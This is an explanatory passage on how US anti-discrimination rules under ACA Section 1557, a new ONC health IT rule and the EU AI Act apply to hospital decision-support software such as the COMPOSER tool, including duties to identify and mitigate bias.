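The most relevant American rule requires hospitals to look for discrimination risks in their software, but not to compare flag rates. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) added a section on "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these protected characteristics, and then to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that such tools range from software to triage flowcharts.

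COMPOSER uses age and sex as inputs, so this duty would probably apply to a federally funded hospital that relied on it. The hospital could look for a risk of discrimination in an obvious way, by comparing how often COMPOSER returns an indeterminate result for each sex. The duty to identify tools does not clearly extend to a detector whose inputs exclude all protected characteristics, even if other variables carry the same information, but the general ban on discrimination still applies. A program that only cleans training data is further from the rule's purpose because it does not support decisions about a patient's care.

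In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The rule's other provisions, including the section on decision support tools, remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

Hospitals may soon get less information from software companies. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software with a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended population, training data and known risks (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). They have also had to apply risk management to the tool. Neither requirement made hospitals count flags. A new federal rule published on 28 October, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes both requirements. It takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

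The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty starts in August 2026 for emergency triage systems and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the August 2026 date, so hospitals that use emergency triage systems need to check which date applies. Hoche and colleagues noted that the draft Act promoted audits for discrimination without explaining how to carry them out.
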